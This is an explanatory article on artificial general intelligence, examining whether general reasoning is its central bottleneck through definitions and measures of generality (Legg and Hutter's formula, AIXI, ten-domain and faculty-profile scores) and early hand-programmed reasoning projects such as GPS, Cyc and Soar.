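# Artificial general intelligence projects and whether general reasoning is the central bottleneck

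## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about how broad and capable a system must be to qualify and whether physical work counts, so they also disagree about how close anyone is to building one. Several large AI companies state AGI as their goal, and smaller research groups have pursued it for decades using different approaches. Nearly all of them hope to achieve general reasoning, which is the ability to draw conclusions and make plans on many kinds of problems, including kinds nobody prepared the system for.

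On one view, general reasoning is the bottleneck, and once a system has it, the rest of the way to AGI and beyond mostly takes more computing power and money. This view is attractive because it reduces a sprawling problem to a single one. But it combines several claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

### Narrow and general systems

For most of the field's history, engineers have built narrow AI, meaning systems for one task or a small family of tasks. Some of these systems are extremely good. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an early example. Its other examples include AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence more accurately than the most capable scientists.

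Neither a chess engine nor AlphaFold can take on a new task, such as checking a contract for errors. A chess engine takes in a board position and returns a move, so it has no way to take in a contract. AlphaFold couldn't take one in either. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) makes the same point about AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, which it rates as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else.

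Skill at one task can fail to transfer even to a similar one. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) points out that AlphaGo could not apply its skill to similar board games. Its successor AlphaZero plays chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as well as Go, but the paper counts it as narrow because it reached that level by playing more than five million games against itself and did not generalise from one game to another. On this account, a general system would learn chess and then use that expertise in shogi.

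With a modern chatbot, by contrast, the user describes the contract job in words and the system attempts it, perhaps badly, without anyone rebuilding or retraining it first. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) makes a similar distinction, describing general-purpose AI as adapting to various tasks, including some for which it had no specific training.

It is hard to say which tasks are new to a system trained on a large share of everything people have written. The British statistician Good raised a similar worry about chess programs in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He complained that a program might beat a grandmaster using only a stored opening trap, which he called a hollow victory. He proposed shuffling White's back row before each game, keeping the bishops on squares of opposite colours, and setting up Black as the mirror image. This gives 1,440 essentially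 distinct starting positions, which makes memorised openings useless but leaves the general principles of chess unchanged. Formal measures of generality and many current tests of reasoning rely on some version of this method.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's 1997 paper on war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology and used the term for machines that could run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle. Gubrud defined them, without requiring consciousness, as systems at least as complex and fast as a human brain that could "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and work wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind.

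The phrase caught on only after others came up with it again. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002 under the provisional title "Real AI", which he knew would cause trouble. He asked friends by email for a better one, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but used it, and heard about Gubrud's paper some years later.

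Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online guide that he still updates, explains that many researchers in this community saw AGI as the original aim of AI, and added the "G" partly to distance themselves from the problem-specific work that had taken over the old name. Wang and Goertzel also both connect the term with the g factor, the general factor that psychologists infer from people's scores on different mental tests and that IQ tests are supposed to measure. The name therefore suggests that intelligence is fundamentally one thing. Goertzel is wary of this suggestion. He writes that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, and that every system will be better at some kinds of problem than others.

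### Some machine-learning vocabulary

Most of the systems now central to the argument are neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula, loosely modelled on connected brain cells, that turns input numbers, which encode something like a picture, a sentence or a board position, into output numbers. Training sets the network's adjustable values, called parameters. The network produces an output, and a program measures how far it is from the desired one, then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times.

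A large language model is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in a text. Given "the capital of Peru is", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training raises the probability of "Lima". To predict well across a vast body of writing, the network has to learn a good deal about the subjects the writing covers. The same network can answer questions by predicting the text that follows them.

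In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and those that earn reward become more likely. It needs no worked examples. AlphaZero, for example, began with the rules of chess and no human games, played against itself, and reinforced whatever led to wins. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reports that after less than 24 hours of training, spread over many processors, it decisively beat Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion. Developers now also apply the method to language models, rewarding correct answers to checkable problems, and call the results reasoning models.

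Compute means the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. Scaling means improving a system with more compute, data, parameters or running copies, without a new kind of method. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which summarises a review by over 100 experts, attributes recent progress to more compute, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets. *AI Safety* (2026), a blog post on the same review, adds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Some of those algorithms and techniques were new kinds of method, so fast progress does not by itself show what scaling alone can do.

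### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

A bottleneck is the part that limits the whole system, so improving anything else helps little. People arguing about AI shift between three meanings of the word: the ability that is hardest to invent, the one that will arrive last, and the one whose improvement today would most raise the performance of the whole system.

The answers can easily differ. An ability that was very hard to invent may already exist, so it is no longer delaying anything. Another may arrive last only because nobody worked on it until late. The ability that would help most today may also not remain the most helpful for long, as a toy calculation shows.

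Suppose a system has three abilities, each scored from 0 to 1, with reasoning at 0.4, learning from experience at 0.6 and perception at 0.8. One simple rule takes the lowest score as the system's overall performance, and another multiplies the three scores together.

| Change | Performance as minimum | Performance as product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.192 |
| Reasoning up from 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
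| Learning up from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.224 |
| Perception up from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.216 |
| Reasoning up from 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.480 |

Under the minimum rule, reasoning is a bottleneck in the strict sense, and improving anything else has no effect on the result. Once reasoning reaches 0.6, learning becomes the limit, and even perfect reasoning would add nothing more. Under the product rule, every improvement helps. Reasoning still raises the product most per point, but it has no advantage when gains are measured in percentages, because a 10% improvement in any of the three raises the product by 10%.

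The best ability to work on also depends on how much effort each improvement takes. If raising reasoning by a tenth of a point takes three times as much work as raising perception by the same amount, then under the product rule each unit of work adds 0.016 when spent on reasoning and 0.024 when spent on perception. The next unit of work is then better spent on perception, even though reasoning is the weakest ability.

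Real work probably mixes the two rules. The minimum rule fits jobs that one missing skill can stop, while the product rule fits jobs with several independent steps that must all succeed, because the chances of success multiply. The choice of rule matters for current systems because their abilities are so uneven. According to *AI Safety*, the international review reports gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions alongside failures on some seemingly simple tasks. If the minimum rule is closer to the truth, those failures determine the system's overall level, and its Olympiad results hardly affect it.

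### The claim in four parts

The bottleneck claim can now be stated exactly. It has four parts:

1. General reasoning is one ability, rather than a collection of skills that share a name.
2. It is the hardest part of AGI to build.
3. Once a system has it, other abilities, such as lasting learning, perception and action, follow cheaply.
4. What then remains is scaling.

Each of these can be true while another is false. Reasoning could be a single ability that is fairly easy to build, while a machine that can tidy a stranger's kitchen takes another generation. Reasoning could also be the hardest and slowest thing to build, yet consist of several abilities (proof, planning, working out causes, reading other people's intentions) that each need a separate solution.

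How hard reasoning is to achieve is also separate from how much it would help with other abilities. A system might reason superbly and still forget within a day what a user taught it, in which case solving the hardest problem would have done little for the others. Or reasoning might prove easier than expected and help a great deal, since a system that reasons well could do some of the engineering for the abilities it lacks. In the toy calculation, the third part of the claim is that the scores are linked, and much of the dispute is about how strong the link is. If every 0.1 gain in reasoning also raised learning and perception by 0.05, up to the ceiling of 1, perfect reasoning would raise the minimum to 0.9 instead of the 0.6 it reaches without the link.

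Finally, scaling could fail even if the rest of the claim is true. Better reasoning might bring all abilities to the human level, and progress might then stop until somebody found a new method. Scaling could also succeed if the rest of the claim is false. If every skill improves separately as networks and datasets grow, then there is no single underlying ability, and gaining one skill doesn't make the others easy to gain. Progress would then be very expensive, but it wouldn't require a new method.

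### Good's argument of 1965

The idea that the last stretch takes little effort is at least sixty years old. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

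A less famous remark in the same paper comes closer to the fourth part of the bottleneck claim. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good conceded that a machine of ordinary attainments would be uneconomical. But if anyone could build one, he thought it "fairly probable" that a machine at double the cost would be ultraintelligent. This is a simple version of the scaling claim, because it relies on spending twice as much and mentions no new principle. Good gave no derivation for the factor of two. He guessed that simulating a whole man might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron.

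The improvements in Good's intelligence explosion come from machines inventing better designs, and Good declined to guess what principles the later machines would devise. A person could believe that machines will do this while doubting that doubling the budget achieves much, or the other way round.

Most of Good's paper deals with meaning and recall, and he did not single out reasoning as the hard part either. He thought the "near magic" of human memory lay in recall, and that simulating human methods of recall would be a big step towards ultraintelligence. He imagined a very large artificial neural network that worked massively in parallel and learned language through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. This anticipated later technology remarkably well, but his timing was off, as he judged it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine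 within the twentieth century.

*Nanotechnology and International Security* gives another reason to expect the last stretch to be easy, which is that machines can be copied. A human expert needs about twenty years of education, whereas the owner of a machine with human-level intelligence can duplicate it and its software as fast as factories can make the hardware. Gubrud concluded that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably surpass human capability. Extra copies count as scaling, and the argument doesn't require a machine smarter than the first, but it does depend on the copies working well together.

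### What different projects accept

AGI projects differ mainly in which parts of the claim they accept, though their techniques also vary a good deal. Wang describes three broad strategies: developing separate functions and connecting them afterwards, designing an overall architecture and then filling in its modules, or starting from one core technique and extending it. A team that builds vision, memory and planning separately is betting that no single ability will produce the others, and it then has to make incompatible theories and techniques work together. A team that extends one technique is making nearly the opposite bet, and it risks finding that the technique can't be extended far enough.

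Language-model developers who put most of their money into larger training runs are counting on scaling to bring much of the remaining progress, whether or not they think of reasoning as one ability. Researchers who focus on learning from experience tend to doubt that other abilities follow from reasoning with little extra effort, and many roboticists doubt that reasoning was ever the hardest part.

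## How generality is defined and measured

Testing whether reasoning is the central bottleneck requires measuring how general a system is and how much of that generality depends on reasoning. Some researchers define intelligence mathematically, with no reference to people, while others compare machines with people one ability at a time. The leading mathematical definition does not treat reasoning separately. Reasoning makes up about a tenth of the most detailed human comparison, but that share depends on choices that could reasonably have been different.

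### Intelligence as average success

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, later wrote the best-known mathematical definition of intelligence with Marcus Hutter. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that returns an observation and a reward after each action. The reward is a number measuring how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins each round, and the player keeps the coins by correctly guessing the number of heads. Guessing one head every time is the best policy if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and switches to a guess that is right more often.

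Nearly any puzzle, game or job fits this format, so Legg and Hutter take a weighted sum of an agent's success over all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its score. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print it, whereas a trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves.

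Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8 and a 10-bit environment a weight of 1/1024, so the simpler one counts 128 times as much. An agent that earns half the possible reward in the 3-bit environment and none in the 10-bit one scores 0.0625 across the pair, while an agent that earns all the reward in the 10-bit environment and none in the 3-bit one scores about 0.001. Complex environments vastly outnumber simple ones, but the weights sum to at most 1, so the environments beyond some level of complexity contribute very little in total.

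Narrow systems therefore score very low. Deep Blue excels in one fairly complex environment, chess, and gets almost no reward elsewhere. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, then usually repeats whatever has worked best. The learner scores higher because nearly every environment has some regularity it can exploit.

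The formula has no term for reasoning, so reasoning affects the score only because some environments reward it. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a much larger reward for sliding down. An agent that looks one step ahead will nearly always rest, while one that looks two steps ahead will climb. The formula also gives simple environments more weight, which rewards inductive reasoning that follows Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Most people follow this principle when they say that 10 comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

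*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is serious because the razor determines every weight in the sum. Someone who sees no reason to expect simple environments has no reason to accept the resulting ranking. Complexity also depends on the programming language used to measure it. Changing the language alters each program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, but a language in which the 10-bit environment took 3 bits and the 3-bit environment took 10 would swap their weights. Legg and Hutter accept that such a change can reorder agents, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the language is simple.

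The definition is also hard to turn into a test, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only asymptotically, so a program can approach the true score but never calculate it exactly. A practical test would have to estimate the score from a random sample of environments. The definition does not mark a human level either. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would score, since much of the brain specialises in processing input from the human senses.

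### The agent with the highest possible score

Hutter also described AIXI, the agent that maximises this score. AIXI predicts and then plans. It predicts using Solomonoff induction, which starts with every computable hypothesis about the environment and gives simpler ones a higher initial probability, using the same weights as the formula. It then raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted the observations well and lowers that of the others. In the toy case, the 3-bit hypothesis starts out 128 times as probable as the 10-bit one. If the 10-bit hypothesis gives each actual observation twice the probability that the 3-bit one does, the two are equally probable after seven observations, and the 10-bit one is eight times as probable after ten.

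The planning part takes this mixture of hypotheses, works through every possible future, and picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, because trying something new already has a high expected reward when the result is likely to be useful later. AIXI stops exploring once it is sure enough about its surroundings. Hutter's theory guarantees that no agent does better on the weighted average across environments, though a specialist can still beat AIXI in a particular one.

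No computer can run AIXI, because its starting probabilities depend on K, which cannot be computed. Even if K were available, working through all the possible futures would be infeasible. Some approximations are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. Other researchers have made the hypotheses computable by penalizing programs for running time as well as length, but those versions remain impractical too.

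AIXI gives some support to two parts of the bottleneck claim. A single procedure is enough for every computable environment, and after that only computing power is missing. But AIXI is general because it checks every hypothesis and every future, which no real project can do. Engineers have to find shortcuts, and the theory does not establish whether one shortcut will work for everything or whether vision, proof and conversation each need their own.

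Genewein and colleagues think current practice resembles AIXI. Training a very large model to predict internet text looks like a limited version of AIXI's prediction part, and letting the model search and plan before it answers looks like the planning part. They consider this an argument, though an incomplete and inconclusive one, that present methods could go a long way. They also warn against comparing AIXI with a finished language model, because AIXI is a learning method. A fair comparison would be between AIXI and the method that trained the model, or between the model and an AIXI that has already seen the same data.

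### Definitions that start from people

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which rates a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers, with five levels based on comparison with people. Genewein and colleagues take their definition of AGI from the "Competent" level, which they describe as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Bakshi reports in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) that Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models of the time as "Emerging" and found no deployed system that had reached "Competent". That rating is now mainly of historical interest. Genewein and colleagues, writing in 2026, describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

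The "most cognitive tasks" standard gives reasoning no fixed weight, because reasoning counts only when a task requires it. A system could also meet the standard while failing badly at a sizeable minority of tasks, and those might be the ones that matter most for a particular job.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AGI to have at least as wide a range of mental abilities as a well-educated adult, and to be at least as good at using them. They test for this in ten domains based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory that puts the g factor at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the ten domains come from a list of sixteen broad human abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory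 ones. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Still missing from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | 1% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | 0% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | 3% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | 10% |
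| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | 7% |
| Total | 27% | 57% | 43% |

On-the-spot reasoning means solving new problems without relying only on learned habits. Induction, or finding the rule behind some examples, is worth four of its ten points. Deduction and working out what other people believe are worth two each, and planning is worth one. The last point is for adaptation, where the system is told only whether each attempt was right and has to infer an unstated sorting rule. GPT-5 lost the adaptation point and two of the four induction points.

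Reasoning accounts for 7 of the 30 points that separate the two models, more than any other domain, but only 3 of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked. Its share of the remaining gap may be a little higher, since Hendrycks and colleagues count visual reasoning, on which GPT-5 scored 0 out of 2, under visual processing. They also stress that most tasks draw on several domains at once. Even so, perfect scores on both kinds of reasoning would have raised GPT-5 only to 62%. By this measure, reasoning was no longer the main gap by 2025.

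That conclusion depends heavily on the equal weights. If reasoning carried half the total and the other nine domains shared the rest, GPT-5 would score about 63%, and reasoning would account for 15 of the 37 missing points. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth and acknowledge that other schemes could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that although psychologists fixed the list of human abilities independently of any verdict about AI, the definition's proponents still had to decide how to adapt the tests, weight the domains, treat memory and combine the results. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement, so a system with no body could not score above 50%. The other half is split equally among quantitative, visual, verbal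 and fluid reasoning, which leaves 12.5% for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to add up the domain scores, which fits badly with their comparison of the mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. That comparison is close to the minimum rule in the earlier toy calculation. They also warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) goes further, arguing that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and compares models under a range of rules for combining their scores.

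The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, shows how much the rule for combining scores matters. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean is zero and would stay zero even with perfect reasoning. A single point for storage would raise the ordinary total from 57% to 58% but the geometric mean from 0% to about 49%. This sensitivity is a reason to distrust the geometric mean as well, since graders have discretion over whether to award that point. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and they accept that different people could arrive at different scores.

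### A profile instead of a total

Google DeepMind's newer framework needs no weights because it doesn't combine scores into a total. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others. Reasoning is again one of ten items, but planning belongs to executive functions here, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count it as reasoning. If general reasoning includes making plans and solving new problems, it covers at least three of the ten faculties.

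To build a profile, evaluators would give the system a broad set of independently checked tasks that it has never seen. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The profile would show what share of those adults the system beats on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the median on any faculty to struggle in at least some real situations.

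Few people would beat the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is larger, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, only about one person in eleven would pass. A machine that met this standard would be more evenly capable than most people.

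The framework began as a plan for measurement, and the profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework and launched a public competition to build the missing tests.

Burnell and colleagues set out to judge what a system can do, whatever mechanism it uses. Yet they also write that automatic pattern matching would not normally count as reasoning, which is a claim about mechanism. Better tests may not remove this tension, because a correct answer looks the same whether it came from reasoning or pattern matching. Unseen tasks help, for the same reason that Good wanted to shuffle the chess pieces, but a system with a broad enough store of patterns might still solve them.

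### A router and a weak chess player

Two awkward cases show where these definitions agree and differ. The first is a program that reads each request and passes it to one of a thousand narrow systems, such as a chess engine, a translator or a tax calculator. Users might take a long time to notice that it has no general ability built in.

Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by its behaviour, so the router is not penalised for having a thousand separate parts. It still scores badly if those parts handle complex tasks. If each one masters a single 20-bit environment, all thousand together add about 0.00095 to the score, slightly less than mastering one 10-bit environment. Specialists in the thousand simplest environments would do far better, but the router would then have to do some learning to identify its environment from observations and rewards alone. This is a small version of AIXI's prediction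 problem.

Human comparisons are easier for the router to satisfy. It could reach the median on most cognitive tasks if its specialists covered most of them, unless learning an unfamiliar task is itself on the list. On the ten-domain score, it could in principle get 90% while failing completely at on-the-spot reasoning. That is short of AGI, but high for a system that cannot handle anything new. Legg and Hutter warned in 2007 that "a collection of specialised algorithms" might earn a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else. Psychologists never had to guard against this because no human test-taker works that way. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions and trying similar but distinct ones, which would catch the cruder cases.

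Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the router as a whole, and they point out that the human brain has modules too. The router would probably still be recognizable from its profile, because it would score below the median in learning and in reasoning about unseen problems, however well it did elsewhere. It would do worst on François Chollet's measure, which rates how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

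The other case is a system that plays chess badly but can write an engine that beats any grandmaster. Legg and Hutter's definition sets no limit on how much an agent may calculate, so the system counts as a strong player if it can run the engine as part of its own calculation before each move. If it can't, it loses its games, but chess has so little weight in the definition that this hardly affects its overall score. An ability to write programs for unfamiliar problems would presumably raise that score far more through other environments, so there is a good case for calling the system general either way.

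A system can also play one game badly and still reach median performance on most tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues include neither chess nor programming among their ten domains, so their verdict would depend on the system's other abilities. They would probably not accept that the engine fixes weak planning, though. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to cover up a weakness elsewhere, such as relying on internet search to make up for unreliable memory.

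Burnell and colleagues would count any built-in tools as part of the system being tested, so a system that could write and run its own chess engine would count as a strong chess player. They admit that this makes intelligence depend on the software around a model, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent. They would partly address this by giving the human sample the same tools, but few people could write a strong chess engine during a test, so the system would keep its advantage.

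Human performance is hard to define if people may use tools. Genewein and colleagues note that people could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. They exclude this as contrary to the spirit of the comparison and set the bar for AGI at roughly what the median individual can do today.

The third part of the bottleneck claim, that other abilities follow from reasoning with little extra work, depends partly on whether the tools a system builds count as its own abilities. If they do, a good reasoner can gain chess by writing a chess program, and it may gain many other skills the same way. If only unaided play counts, writing the program doesn't improve its chess. The rest of the dispute over this part is about which abilities a system can really build for itself. Chess is an easy example because programmers have known how to write strong engines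 for decades.

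## Projects that programmed reasoning by hand

For the first decades of AI, researchers treated reasoning as a procedure that somebody could write down. In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon finished Logic Theorist, a program that worked only on logic. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described a more ambitious successor, the General Problem Solver (GPS). GPS kept its problem-solving method separate from its information about any particular problem, so a user could give it a new kind of problem without changing the method.

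Newell came to hold a view close to the first part of the bottleneck claim, that general reasoning is one ability. According to Anderson's *Problem Solving and Learning* (1993), Newell argued that all higher-level thinking is problem solving, and that a routine task differs from a hard puzzle mainly in how much searching it takes.

### The General Problem Solver on three discs

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, A, B and C, and a stack of discs on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The aim is to move the whole stack to peg C, one disc at a time, without putting a disc on a smaller one. To give GPS this puzzle, a user describes the possible states (which disc is on which peg) and the operators (the legal moves and the conditions for each).

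GPS then uses means-ends analysis. It compares the current state with the goal and picks the most important difference, which here is the largest disc out of place. It looks for an operator that would remove that difference and applies it if it can. If something blocks the operator, GPS makes removing the obstacle a new goal and runs the same procedure on it. With three discs, the steps are as follows.

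| Current goal | Obstacle | What GPS does |
|---|---|---|
| Large disc to C | Medium disc is on top of it | Sets a subgoal: medium disc to B |
| Medium disc to B | Small disc is on top of it | Sets a subgoal: small disc to C |
| Small disc to C | None | Move 1: small disc to C |
| Medium disc to B | None | Move 2: medium disc to B |
| Large disc to C | Small disc is on C | Move 3: small disc to B |
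| Large disc to C | None | Move 4: large disc to C |
| Medium disc to C | Small disc is on top of it | Move 5: small disc to A |
| Medium disc to C | None | Move 6: medium disc to C |
| Small disc to C | None | Move 7: small disc to C |

The puzzle takes at least seven moves to solve. A blind search has two possible first moves and at most three at each later step, which gives up to 1,458 sequences of seven moves. Only one of them solves the puzzle, and GPS finds it directly.

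People seem to do something similar. Anderson reports that the time they take to make a move in this puzzle correlates strongly with the number of subgoals they have to set first. But they don't necessarily start that way. *Models of Problem Solving* (Goldwater, 2010) describes a study in which one person tried the five-disc version four times. At first she followed simple rules, such as not moving the same disc twice in a row, but by the third attempt she had learned to use subgoals, the strategy that GPS's programmers built in.

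### Why it did not spread to ordinary problems

If a problem has 10 options at each step and takes 10 steps to solve, there are 10^10, or ten billion, possible paths. A computer that checks a million paths a second could check them all in under three hours. At 20 steps, it would need about three million years. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three more steps in the same time. Researchers call this growth in the number of paths the combinatorial explosion.

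Means-ends analysis discards options that don't reduce an important difference. If it leaves two of the ten options at each step, a 20-step problem has about a million paths, which the same computer could check in a second. But somebody has to tell the program which differences matter and which operators reduce them. For the Tower of Hanoi, this takes a few lines.

Means-ends analysis takes far more knowledge in everyday life, as an example that Anderson quotes from Newell and Simon shows. A father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance, and a car changes distance, but his car won't start. It needs a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and he can telephone the shop to ask for one. This reasoning depends mostly on already knowing what cars, batteries, shops and telephones do.

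Goldwater sorts problems by how clearly defined they are and how much knowledge they require. The Tower of Hanoi is well defined and requires little knowledge, diagnosing a patient is well defined but requires a lot, and winning an election requires a lot and is poorly defined. GPS did best on problems like the Tower of Hanoi. In *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, Ernst and Newell (1967) examined how to describe problems to such a program. In their 1969 book, they reported applying GPS to eleven kinds of task, most of them puzzles or formal exercises.

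In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded British science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. In his survey, the main part of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he identified the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of disappointment. He found that problem-solving programs worked "when and only when" their programmers had built in substantial human knowledge of the subject. His example of success was DENDRAL, which used detailed chemical knowledge to work out the structure of compounds from mass-spectrometer data. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade after the report.

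Lighthill spent only two months on his study, and some of his judgements have aged badly, such as his view that machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach. His diagnosis of programs like GPS has held up better because it rests on arithmetic as well as on the record up to 1972.

How much this weakens the bottleneck claim depends on what counts as reasoning. If it means getting from a stated problem to a solution, researchers had a general method by 1957, and the other abilities did not follow easily. A defender of the claim could fairly answer that the real reasoning was choosing the states, operators and important differences, which people did before GPS started. But reasoning in that sense depends on a great deal of knowledge about the world, and building in that knowledge could be the harder job.

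### Cyc and the price of common sense

Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense, in 1984. According to the project's own account, quoted by Wang, the team expected to encode at least a million facts on subjects from weather to money to history. The total eventually reached tens of millions of facts and rules.

Cyc's staff write these in a formal language called CycL. One rule might be that mothers are older than their children. Given that Ann is Ben's mother, an inference engine (a program that applies the rules) can derive that Ann is older than Ben, though nobody entered that fact. Staff also divide the knowledge into contexts, so vampires can exist in the context of *Dracula* but not in that of biology. The combinatorial explosion remains a problem because a large store of rules allows a huge number of chains of inference, so Cyc's engineers wrote many specialised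 reasoning modules that handle common kinds of question quickly.

Project Halo, which the investment company Vulcan ran in the early 2000s, was one of the clearest independent tests of this approach. Cyc's developers and two other teams each encoded 70 pages of an advanced school chemistry syllabus, and their systems then answered questions they had not seen before. All three performed about as well as the median human candidate and could print out the reasoning behind their answers. But the encoding cost roughly $10,000 a page, so a 1,000-page textbook would cost about $10 million at the same rate.

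Lenat died in 2023. The company he founded, Cycorp, sells the technology to businesses, and Wang's guide, updated in February 2026, still lists Cyc as an active AGI project. Four decades of work have produced useful applications but not the general system promised in the early plans. A fair defence is that nobody knows how much common sense is enough, but that also makes it hard to say what result would show that the approach had failed.

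### Soar and ACT-R

After GPS, Newell built Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support every kind of thinking. It represents knowledge as production rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then do this", and uses them to propose and choose operators, much as GPS did.

When Soar's rules don't determine what to do next, it reaches what its designers call an impasse. It sets a subgoal of resolving the impasse, searches for an answer, and stores the result as a new rule. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, its rules may not determine whether to move the small disc to peg B or peg C first. Soar looks ahead, finds that C leads to a solution, and stores a rule for choosing C. Next time it makes the move without searching. Soar can also model how people learn. Ruiz and Newell (1989), in *Tower-noticing triggers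 strategy-change in the Tower of Hanoi*, used it to explain why people change strategy on the puzzle.

This form of learning mostly speeds up conclusions that Soar could already have reached by searching. It doesn't add any new knowledge about cars or batteries. Later versions added reinforcement learning and long-term memories for facts and past events, which partly make up for this.

Soar's best-known result came from a military training exercise in 1997. A version called TacAir-Soar flew all the simulated American fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours, following orders and coordinating with people and other simulated pilots. It needed more than 5,000 rules about air combat, so supplying knowledge was again a large part of the work. Laird and others still maintain Soar, and Laird published an updated introduction to it in 2022.

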